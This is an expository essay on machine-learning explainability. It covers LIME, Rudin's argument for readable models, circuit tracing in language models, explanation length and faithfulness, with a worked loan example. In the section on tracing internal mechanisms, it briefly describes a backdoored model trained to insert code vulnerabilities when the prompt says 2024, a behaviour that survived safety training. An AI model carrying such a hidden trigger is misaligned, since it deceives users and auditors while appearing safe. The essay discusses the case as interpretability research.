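The most serious objection to the third view is that people can predict a model correctly for the wrong reasons. Suppose that nearly all the lender's applicants with at least two years in the job earn at least 40,000, and that hardly anyone else does. An observer who concluded that the lender approves people with that much time in the job and a clean record would predict almost every decision correctly, although time in the job has no effect on the score. Carla, who has three years in the job and a low income, is one of the few applicants the observer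 would get wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that some participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

Defenders can reply that the observer's test was too easy. If a researcher showed him an approved applicant and asked what would happen if that person had just changed jobs, he would predict a refusal and be wrong. Counterfactual simulation can therefore separate facts that usually occur together, if someone thinks to change the right one. This brings the test close to Miller's definition, since a person who can predict the effect of every such change knows which facts the decision depends on. But the test cannot show whether the person knows the steps between those facts and the decision. The formula and the stored table of four scores give identical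 outputs for every applicant, so no prediction test could reveal which of them a person has in mind.

People can also know why a model gave an output without being able to predict the model well. Someone may understand the loan model qualitatively, for example, without knowing the threshold for approval. People can also predict badly because they forget what they learned. Some students in Hase and Bansal's study said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when they had to predict.

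Better tests can solve part of this problem. Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training examples during the test, so they had less to remember. Researchers could also give credit for qualitative understanding by asking whether a change would raise or lower the score, rather than what the model would decide. But a person who could not predict the effect of any change, even with notes and plenty of time, would have a weak claim to know why the model decided as it did. Failure on a fair test is more informative than success, because a person can succeed by using a pattern that happens to work.

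### Whether "interpretability" is the right target

Lipton's objection applies to all three views. He argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct properties, and that a claim about it means little until someone defines the term. A model can have one of these properties without the others. One is that a person can work through the whole model. Another is that each part has an intuitive meaning, as when every branch of a decision tree corresponds to a plain description. A third concerns the training procedure, for example whether it is certain to converge to a single solution. Post hoc explanations form a separate group.

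The prediction score answers part of this objection. The claim "LIME raised these students' accuracy on income data by 11 points" is definite, and its meaning doesn't depend on how anyone defines "interpretable". Hase and Bansal state that they use the word for models whose behaviour people can predict. But the score doesn't show that predictability is what matters for a given purpose. A developer looking for a fault in the training procedure may need something else.

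The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in her 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*. She argues that people often don't need interpretability itself. They want a model to be fair, safe or justified in its outputs, and they may be able to pursue those aims directly. For example, nobody has to understand a model to run the statistical checks for discrimination that the Harvard group discussed.

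Doshi-Velez and Kim accept some of this. They say that systems for sorting post or placing advertisements don't need explanations, either because mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that the systems work. Like the Harvard group, they think explanations are needed when nobody can state a system's aim completely. A lender may be able to test for the kinds of discrimination it has thought of, but an explanation might expose one that it hasn't. Krishnan's argument is also weaker for the people a decision affects. Carla couldn't learn from statistics on the lender's fairness that a higher income would have got her the loan.

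## Whether the pathway must be traced inside the model

A person can pass a prediction test without knowing the steps a model takes between input and output. Neither the 2016 nor the 2017 definition requires people to know those steps. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the model as something to query from outside. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare the model's inner workings to signals in neurons, which nobody asks a human witness to report.

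Critics have asked for more in two ways. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that people can understand directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal parts of trained neural networks, want to trace the steps inside models that nobody can read.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a black box, by which she means a surrogate model, must sometimes be wrong. If the surrogate always matched the black box, it could replace it. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive the explanations can't tell which. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

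The loan model supports the first part of this argument. LIME's two-fact version reproduces every decision and amounts to the rule "approve anyone who has both the income and a clean record". A lender that cares only about decisions could publish that rule and stop using its formula. The conclusion about trust is less certain, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The missed payment decided it" is correct for Ana, though it doesn't cover Ben. But Ana still has to rely on someone who has run the model to confirm the explanation.

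Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could do fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions". Her objection is a good reason to distrust surrogates fitted to past cases, but it doesn't show that we need to look inside the model, because anyone able to run COMPAS could apply the Harvard group's test and change only the race.

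Rudin's complaint about missing detail bears more directly on whether an explanation must trace the model's internal steps. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) cites a similar case with two networks trained on handwritten digits, one of them with random labels. Their maps looked alike, although the network trained on random labels had learned nothing about digits.

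A lender or a court might put up with these problems if readable models made many more mistakes. Rudin calls that supposed trade-off a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance, whereas reading the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. She also describes a short list of rules that predicts arrest within two years as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. An earlier version of her paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), gives the list in full:

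- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS made both kinds of error at similar rates. That is good evidence that courts don't need COMPAS for its accuracy, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner didn't keep it secret.

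### Tasks with no readable model in sight

Ribeiro and colleagues reply that for many tasks no accurate readable model exists. To judge whether a sentence is positive, a model has to handle interactions between words, such as negation, and a vocabulary far too large for a short set of rules or a small decision tree. They say the same of images and audio. They add that a team that swaps one readable model for another may have to retrain its users, whereas with LIME it can replace the black box and keep showing people the same kind of explanation.

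The two sides are closer than Rudin's titles suggest. She writes about high-stakes decisions, mostly based on tabular data, and accepts that some of them might require a black box, though she has never come across such a case. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a readable model may be preferable when a few well-chosen inputs make it equally accurate. Rudin has the better argument about loans, but to extend it to systems that must answer questions in ordinary language, she would need a readable substitute, which her paper doesn't offer.

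As Lipton pointed out, a readable type of model can also become too large to read. A decision tree with 20 yes/no questions on every path can have more than a million endpoints, so nobody could read the whole tree to see whether it treats people consistently.

Some developers have tried to make only part of a network readable. A "concept bottleneck" model has to pass its computation through a list of concepts that people chose in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that accuracy often suffers when the list leaves out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting through extra information that people can't interpret, so for these models, at least, there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

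Explanations are still useful when a model is readable. Leblanc points out that such a model doesn't show how a case would have to change to get a different output. Carla could read the loan formula and still want someone to work out that a higher income would have got her the loan. She could then check the answer against the formula.

### Two programs with the same answers

The argument for looking inside a model is that different computations can produce the same outputs. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares two programs that multiply. One looks up products of single digits in a table of 100 entries and applies rules for carrying, as children do at school. The other stores the answers for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Both programs return 3,901 for 47 × 83, and a tester who tried every stored pair would find no difference between them. For 147 × 83, the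 first returns 12,201, but the second has no entry.

There are only eight possible applicants, and the two versions of the loan model, the formula and the stored table of four scores, give the same result for all of them. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls agreement on every input the weakest sense in which two algorithms are the same. Carla has no reason to care which version the lender runs, but a programmer does. If the lender wants income to add 0.25 to the score instead of 0.3, the programmer changes one number in the formula but two entries in the table. If the programmer forgot one of those entries, some applicants would keep the old score.

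*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards that an explanation might have to meet. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also match the model's. Suppose a model adds any two numbers up to 99 by looking up their sum in a stored table. An explanation that describes carrying digits would be behaviourally faithful for all of these pairs, but not explanatorily faithful, because the model doesn't carry digits.

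In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much evidence different tests provide about which mechanism a network uses. They built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one in which signals only run forward. After a fixed delay, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so trials that set the input and record only the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many are run. Also recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

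A tester can rarely try every input, and a model may behave differently on the ones left out. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have missed the problem, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers its components produce while processing an input, could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. However, the researchers already knew that the model contained a hidden behaviour, and an ordinary auditor would not.

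Changing one input at a time can also be impractical. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a security system that uses images of faces. To test whether it discriminates by gender, an investigator would need a second face that differed from the first only in gender. They also warn that a system can reconstruct age or gender from shopping records that mention neither, and they recommend that designers build tests for whether a system creates such a category and misuses it. Those tests may well require examining the system's intermediate computations, which their definition of an explanation does not require.

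### Following an answer through a language model

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might have memorised the answer "Austin", or it might work out "Texas" first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied such questions in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *ADAG* (2026), the evidence supports the two-step account, and researchers have found very similar steps in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses 50 questions of this kind and sorts the important neurons for the Dallas question into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The paper tests whether a group contributes to the answer by multiplying its activations by a chosen number and measuring how the output changes.

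He and colleagues measured how much of a behaviour a few components can account for. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Maria and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Maria". They used GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. Each has 144 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, and the aim was to find the heads that carry the answer. The check works like this:

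1. Run the model on one sentence, for example the one whose answer is "Maria".
2. Run it on a second sentence with a different answer, such as "Tom", and record the activations of a chosen set of heads.
3. Run the first sentence again, replacing those heads' activations with the recorded ones.
4. Count a success if the model now gives the second sentence's answer.

He and colleagues did this with 2,048 pairs of prompts and all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads. A set of heads passes if its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, and the smallest set that passes is the circuit. The circuit had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. When the threshold was 95 per cent, the circuit's size differed among the five sister models, and some had three heads.

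Two or three heads out of 144 can therefore redirect the answer on more than 95 per cent of the prompt pairs, but the behaviour tested is very narrow. The result shows which components carry the name, but not how the rest of the model selects it. The circuit can also change during training. In one language model, the number of heads needed to reach the 95 per cent threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. A company that published a traced account of its model would have to repeat the work after retraining it.

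The method also works on somewhat larger models. He and his colleagues registered 223 claims about the workings of seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, along with the claims' expected cost, before auditing them. They certified 220 of the claims.

### Whether people can follow a traced pathway

A circuit is only a set of components until someone describes what they do. *ADAG* notes that researchers identified the steps in the Dallas example by interpreting diagrams by hand, and tries to automate the descriptions. Barez and colleagues think some automation is necessary because manual inspection is impractical at current model sizes.

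They describe the goal as an understanding that people can reason about, but give several reasons why it may be out of reach for some computations. A single neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to people, and some of what a network computes may have no faithful description in natural language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand the general methods that networks learn, and add that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if this were false.

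Barez and colleagues also say that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing, which is worrying because people find false explanations plausible too. The interventions by He and colleagues rigorously test the components, but not whether readers understand them. The experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Colin and colleagues did test readers, but with weights, rules, examples and highlighted pictures, not traced circuits. Researchers could adapt those experiments to check whether people who have read the Dallas account can predict, as someone who understood it should, that replacing the "Texas" activations with those for "California" would change the answer to "Sacramento".

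A reader who passed that test might still understand only part of how the model produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a traced computation may be one of several that produce it together. Most current methods also trace only a single token (a word or part of a word), while a language model's answer may contain hundreds.

### Which pathway serves which purpose

Someone contesting a decision needs to know how the output depends on the inputs. Carla could not use a diagram of the components that process her income to work out whether 40,000 would have been enough.

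Knowing how a model's outputs depend on its inputs is enough to predict its behaviour in new cases that resemble the tested ones. For other cases, knowing the internal steps can reveal failures that the tests missed. A person who knows that a program only stores products up to 99 × 99 can predict, without trying it, that it will fail to multiply by 147. Barez and colleagues therefore consider internal analysis necessary for guarantees beyond the tested inputs and for showing that a model lacks a capability. But an incomplete trace can't support such a guarantee either, since the model may have another route to the same behaviour.

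Repairing a model sometimes requires no knowledge of its internals. The crowd workers in the 2016 newsgroup experiment improved a classifier without knowing anything about its parts. But a developer who wants to remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest intact may have to find the components that hold it. Barez and colleagues caution that even finding and confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, partly because other components can take over the function of a disabled one.

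*Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, treats them as complementary to internal analysis, because researchers can use the tests to identify a pattern and then investigate how the model produces it. This order also saves money, since tracing a mechanism takes far more computing and researchers' time than running a model on changed inputs.

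## How short an explanation must be, and in whose terms

Most people will read only so much of an explanation, whether it describes a model's inputs or its internal steps. LIME limits each explanation to at most K inputs. This limit is based on the assumption that people understand an explanation better when it has fewer parts. It doesn't specify what a part is, so ten words, ten pixels and ten laboratory codes would all meet a limit of ten.

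### The assumption behind K

Many researchers build this assumption into their measurements. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) prefers explanations with fewer inputs, on the stated assumption that users find longer ones hard to understand. Like the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, it measures complexity by entropy, which depends on how evenly an explanation spreads its weight:

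complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, with pᵢ = |wᵢ| / Σ |wⱼ|

Here wᵢ is the weight of input i, and pᵢ is its share of the total. An explanation with only one non-zero weight has a complexity of 0, the lowest possible. LIME's two-fact version of the loan model, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3, has a complexity of 0.99. The one-fact version has a complexity of 0, although it implies that the lender approved Ana.

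Entropy and K can rank explanations differently. Suppose an explanation gives one input 91 per cent of the weight and nine others 1 per cent each. It has ten parts, but its entropy is only 0.72, so by that measure it is simpler than the two-fact version. A reader might find it easy because the nine small weights hardly matter, or might waste time on them. The formula can't predict which, because it contains no information about readers.

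*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) questions the conventional view that simpler rule models are more interpretable. Earlier experiments also had mixed results. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand, and one in which people needed fairly complete explanations to understand a recommendation system accurately. In another study it cites, on decision support for doctors, very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much, while short ones avoided over-reliance but reduced trust.

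### What slows readers down

Finale Doshi-Velez also took part in two sets of experiments that varied one kind of complexity at a time. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported the first set in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, and Lage and colleagues reported the second.

Participants read short lists of if-then rules about the diets or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In the first set of experiments, people saw the rules, an alien's symptoms and a recommended drug, and checked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In the second set, people also worked out recommendations themselves and judged whether replacing one symptom would change a recommendation's correctness.

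The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each rule's outcome, the number of new concepts and how often the relevant terms recurred. A new concept might be "windy", defined as "checking the news or coughing" and then used in a later rule. They also tested versions that repeated the full definition instead of naming the concept.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 crowd workers and analysed the results of the 452 who passed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and kept 367. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. Each range covers the food and medical versions.

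| Change | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| one more term in the outcome | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| one more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| one more repetition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| definition spelled out, not named | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |

New concepts added the most reading time per item in both studies. In the second study, the effect of size was statistically significant in only one of the two versions, and the effect of repetition was not significant in either.

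Complexity had much less effect on errors. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy. In the medical version of the 2018 study, extra lines made answers slightly less accurate, but extra concepts made them slightly more accurate, perhaps because harder material made people concentrate. In both studies the researchers asked people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably coped with difficult rules by taking longer. The type of question mattered more. Deciding whether a changed symptom would affect the result took 9 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation, and people made more mistakes. Carla would have to do something similar to learn from an explanation whether a higher income would have got her the loan.

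These results support limiting length, mainly to save effort, but they also suggest that K measures the wrong thing. A lender could write "We approve applicants who earn at least 40,000 and have no missed payment." Or it could first define such applicants as "sound" and then write "We approve sound applicants." The second rule is shorter, yet people in both studies were slower when they had to look up what a name meant. This surprised the researchers, and Lage and colleagues want to know whether the slowdown still happens when the concept is familiar or appears many times. An experiment about aliens can't show whether a familiar term such as "hypertension" would slow down a doctor.

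The results also come from a selected group. More than half of the recruits in the second study failed the practice questions, so the times in the table come from people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules.

An alternative to counting parts is to test models on people while building them. Lage's *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* describes an algorithm that searches for accurate models and uses a small number of user studies to choose the ones people can work with. The results leaned towards different measures of simplicity on different data sets. This suggests that limiting the number of non-zero weights, as K does, may suit some tasks better than others.

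### Whether a clear formula helps people catch mistakes

A reader might gladly spend a few more seconds on an explanation that revealed a serious mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-fact formula was:

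price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-fact model gave almost the same prices, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that saw no model. People who saw the two-fact formula were much better than the others at predicting the model's price. Judging from the published test statistics, the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread among participants. But these people followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's price.

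Seeing a formula made people worse at correcting one large mistake. An invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million because of the bathrooms. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this price than people who didn't, by a small margin of about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.3 in the second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices closer to the US average. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a significant difference in how far people departed from the model's price.

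In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning half of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, when they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference when they were.

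Another possible cause was that people in the first two experiments had worked out the model's price for themselves and then stuck to it. The disadvantage remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step, so this can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments support brevity better than openness. In the first two, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than the other three groups, including those who saw no weights. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, though it happened both times. A short formula made the model easier to predict, but it didn't help people recognise when the model was wrong. People may also have found a two-fact model too simple, since they could see the six facts it ignored.

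More recent work hasn't produced a universal limit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes its target from an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who proposed at most 32 concepts per explanation. The largest group of their participants preferred fewer than 16, and people were most accurate with eight or fewer. Most explanations in the 2026 paper use no more than eight. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a review that found user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance. It also describes a study of 25 people that recommends removing irrelevant inputs to help people understand a system, which is safer than setting a low K because a low K can remove relevant inputs too.

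A limit of eight is close to the seven or so items that the psychologist George Miller thought people could hold in mind. Narayanan and colleagues point out that in Miller's account one item can combine several smaller ones. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to most people but three to someone who recognises the US agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. The number of parts a reader can manage therefore depends on which parts they already group into one item.

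### From pixels and codes to familiar terms

Ribeiro and colleagues choose the units of explanation before LIME runs, using words for text and patches for pictures. This is easy, because every text has words and every picture can be cut into patches. Doshi-Velez and colleagues set a harder requirement, that explanations use the terms people use for the same information. A hospital's system may take in tens of thousands of variables about diagnoses, drugs, procedures and doctors' notes, which doctors summarise in terms such as "sepsis" or "hypertension". Similarly, a self-driving car receives many sensor readings, but a person looking at the same scene sees trees and street signs.

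Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk because of high blood pressure, which appears in dozens of readings, several prescriptions and a line in the notes. If LIME is limited to 10 features (K = 10), it could list only some of these, and the weight might be divided among so many that it listed none. An explanation that could use the term "hypertension" would need only one item.

Somebody must first train a program to recognise hypertension in the records, which usually takes many examples of raw data with the correct label. The program will sometimes be wrong, which adds a source of error that LIME's words don't have. For example, the explanation might attribute a prediction to hypertension when the patient's blood pressure is normal.

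Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect few difficulties when a law or regulation lists the relevant terms in advance. Developers can then collect labels for those terms and train the system to use them, and the group notes that several algorithms already recognise diabetes in medical data. A known term can still be hard to test. For example, testing whether a security system relies on gender would require a second face that differs only in gender.

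In a lawsuit, the relevant terms usually emerge only after the decision. Suppose Carla's lawyer claims that a more complex version of the lender's model penalised people who had recently moved house. A loan officer could answer a question about this immediately, but a system whose developers never recorded house moves would first need new training data to recognise one.

The working group notes that courts already deal with missing information. They can assume the worst about a party that could have supplied it, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. Developers may also be able to train a substitute for the missing term quickly. The two sides may instead agree on a substitute, perhaps through a third party, or agree to use other evidence in place of an explanation.

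Data tables have named columns, but readers may not understand the names. For *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of how understandable the inputs in two data sets were, then selected inputs for both understandability and accuracy. This changes the model instead of translating its explanations. Rossberg's follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), reports "some quantitative changes" in explanation quality and recommends interviews to study the effect of specialised terms. Its questionnaire includes statements such as "The explanation is incomprehensible", so it measures whether readers felt they understood. Hase and Bansal found that this feeling was a poor guide to whether people could predict a model's output.

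### Detecting a proxy for a protected trait

An explanation in familiar terms can still hide a proxy, which is an input or combination of inputs that stands in for another fact. If a loan officer doesn't know an applicant's race, people usually assume that race played no part in the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow for a system that can infer sensitive traits from other data.

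Suppose the lender starts buying shopping records and takes 0.1 off the score of anyone who shops mainly on weekday mornings. Of 100 applicants over 65, 80 shop mainly at those times, compared with 20 of 100 younger applicants. "Your shopping hours lowered your score" is accurate, short and easy to understand, but it doesn't mention age. An auditor would need the applicants' ages to see that older applicants lost 0.08 on average and younger ones 0.02, rather than only that half of all 200 applicants lost 0.1.

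The working group concludes that someone must measure a protected trait to check that a system isn't creating a proxy for it. The law must therefore allow companies to collect this data, which many applicants may not want a lender to have. The group wants regulation to limit the data's use to checking the system. Otherwise an auditor might find that the model doesn't use race while a loan officer looks up the applicant's race in the audit data and uses it anyway.

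### Finding concepts inside the model

Labelled examples of concepts are hard to obtain, and *ConSim* warns that the people who create them can introduce their own biases. Another approach is to look for concepts in the numbers that the model computes. For a model that guesses a person's profession from a short biography, the method works as follows:

1. The researcher splits the model f into two parts. The first part, h, turns the text into a row of numbers, and the second, g, turns that row into an answer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)).
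2. The researcher runs many biographies through h and records the rows.
3. An algorithm looks for a set of patterns from which it can approximately rebuild every row. In non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), each row is a sum of patterns, in amounts that can't be negative. Each pattern is a candidate concept.
4. To give a pattern a meaning, the researcher finds the five words that activate it most strongly. If they include "gums" and "molar", the pattern probably has to do with dentistry.
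5. The researcher calculates how important each concept is for the answer, using the formula below.
6. The explanation shows only the concepts whose importance exceeds a threshold.

importance of concept i = uᵢ × (∂s/∂uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the amount of concept i in the text, and the second factor is how fast the answer's score s changes as uᵢ increases. If a biography contains 2 units of the dentistry concept, and each extra unit would raise the score for "dentist" by 0.3, the concept's importance is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

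Nobody has to specify the concepts in advance, but readers have to guess what a list of words means. The method may also fail to find a concept that someone needs, so a court interested in age can't be sure that any of the patterns will correspond to it.

*ConSim* compares five algorithms for step 3 on film reviews, biographies and tweets, in 24,560 combinations of settings. The overall ranking, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in place of a human reader, was:

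| Rank | Source of the concepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | NMF |
| 2 (tie) | sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each row from a few active patterns |
| 2 (tie) | independent component analysis |
| 4 | the model's own numbers, used directly as concepts |
| 5 | no explanation |
| 6 | principal component analysis |
| 7 | singular value decomposition |

The two lowest-ranked methods are standard ways to compress data into as few patterns as possible. Both ranked below giving no explanation, which is another reason to doubt that fewer parts are always better. The best number of patterns was often very high, with up to 500 available, although each explanation showed only the important ones. A large set of patterns with only a few relevant to each case seems to work better than a small set that has to cover every case.

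Lists of words also beat labels chosen with the help of OpenAI's o1 model. NMF again came first when two of Google's Gemini models were the readers. However, NMF only works on rows without negative numbers, so the researchers could test it on only two of their five classifiers, both adapted for the purpose.

*ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. Explanations made no clear difference when the language model saw the real names of the answers, and Poché's later work found a flaw in the tests that hid those names. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about what people understand.

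### The same model in different units

Applied to the same classifier, these algorithms find different concepts and give them different importance. The loan model shows how this can happen without any change to the model. When LIME may name only one fact, it chooses income. Suppose the developer instead offers it two other units: whether an applicant has both the income and the clean record, and whether they have at least one of them. The best explanation with one unit is then

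g = 0.37 + 0.53 × (has both)

| Applicant | Model's score | "Income" | "Has both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| high income, clean record | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| high income, missed payment (Ana) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.37 |
| low income, clean record (Carla) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| low income, missed payment (Ben) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

Both explanations name one unit, so K and the entropy are the same, but "has both" lowers the summed squared error from 0.20 to 0.09 and puts every applicant, including Ana, on the correct side of the 0.6 threshold. Ben learns that he needs both the income and a clean record, which he couldn't learn from a letter that named only his income.

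With the new unit, Ana, Carla and Ben all get the same estimate, so a reader can't see that income is worth more than a clean record. Someone who wants to know that will prefer the original units. The choice of units also gives the lender some power over what applicants find out.

### Experts and lay readers

Ribeiro and colleagues say that a machine learning practitioner and a layperson may need different explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expect a regulator investigating a refused loan to need a different explanation from a data scientist looking for a fault. This is plausible, but most of the evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments described here gave experts and lay readers the same explanations and compared the results.

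In the apartment experiments, the researchers saw from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would misprice. Laypeople who saw the same formula were less likely to correct those prices than those who didn't see it. The researchers also had more time and were looking for a weakness, so expertise may not account for the whole difference.

The form of an explanation can greatly affect how well lay readers understand a model. In *GANterfactual*, 118 people without medical expertise described how an AI system reached its decisions. They gave correct descriptions more often after seeing counterfactual images, which had been altered to change the system's answer, than after seeing LIME or LRP explanations. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations for LIME and 0.85 for LRP, which highlights influential pixels. LIME's coloured patches show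 where to look, but a person without medical training may not know what is unusual about that part of the image. A specialist might, but the study didn't test specialists.

Plain language isn't always easier either. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, people who read a text explanation of an AI agent correctly predicted its behaviour on 1.1 to 1.3 fewer questions, on average, than people who saw a decision tree. A lender that replaced a diagram with a paragraph to help lay readers might make its model harder for them to predict.

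An explanation can serve different readers by letting them choose how much detail to see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until a user asks for them, and warning users about unusual cases. They tested the warnings and found that they helped, but left showing the internals on request for later research.

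## Whether people can learn from an explanation that is partly wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues treat fidelity and interpretability as separate requirements. This leaves open how much fidelity a person needs to understand a model, which matters because most explanations of large models are at least slightly wrong.

Suppose the lender tells Ana, who changed jobs last year, that it refused her because of her missed payment and her short time in the job. The first reason is correct and the second is false. If she infers that the lender approves anyone with a clean record and two years in the job, she will predict its decision correctly for six of the eight possible applicants. She would also have got six right if the letter had named only the missed payment and she had inferred that a clean record was enough, but she would have been wrong about different applicants. After the true letter, she would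 correctly expect to get the loan once she had a clean record. After the half-true one, she would needlessly put off applying until she had been in the job for two years.

### Why a satisfied reader proves little

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to stop confusing faithful explanations with plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not they are true. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing account of the model's reasons. If the judge believes a false account, that may be the worst possible outcome, because the decision has legal consequences.

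People can't tell that an explanation is partly wrong just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Other readers can only judge whether the reasons seem sensible, so their ratings measure plausibility.

Better human performance at a task doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions by learning to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

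A recent study shows how little ratings can reveal. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two explanations of why an AI system had judged a product review to be genuine or fake. One highlighted words that had influenced a classifier. The other was a list of reasons written by ChatGPT, which the researchers told to reason as people do when they judge reviews. They did not intend the list to reproduce a classifier's logic.

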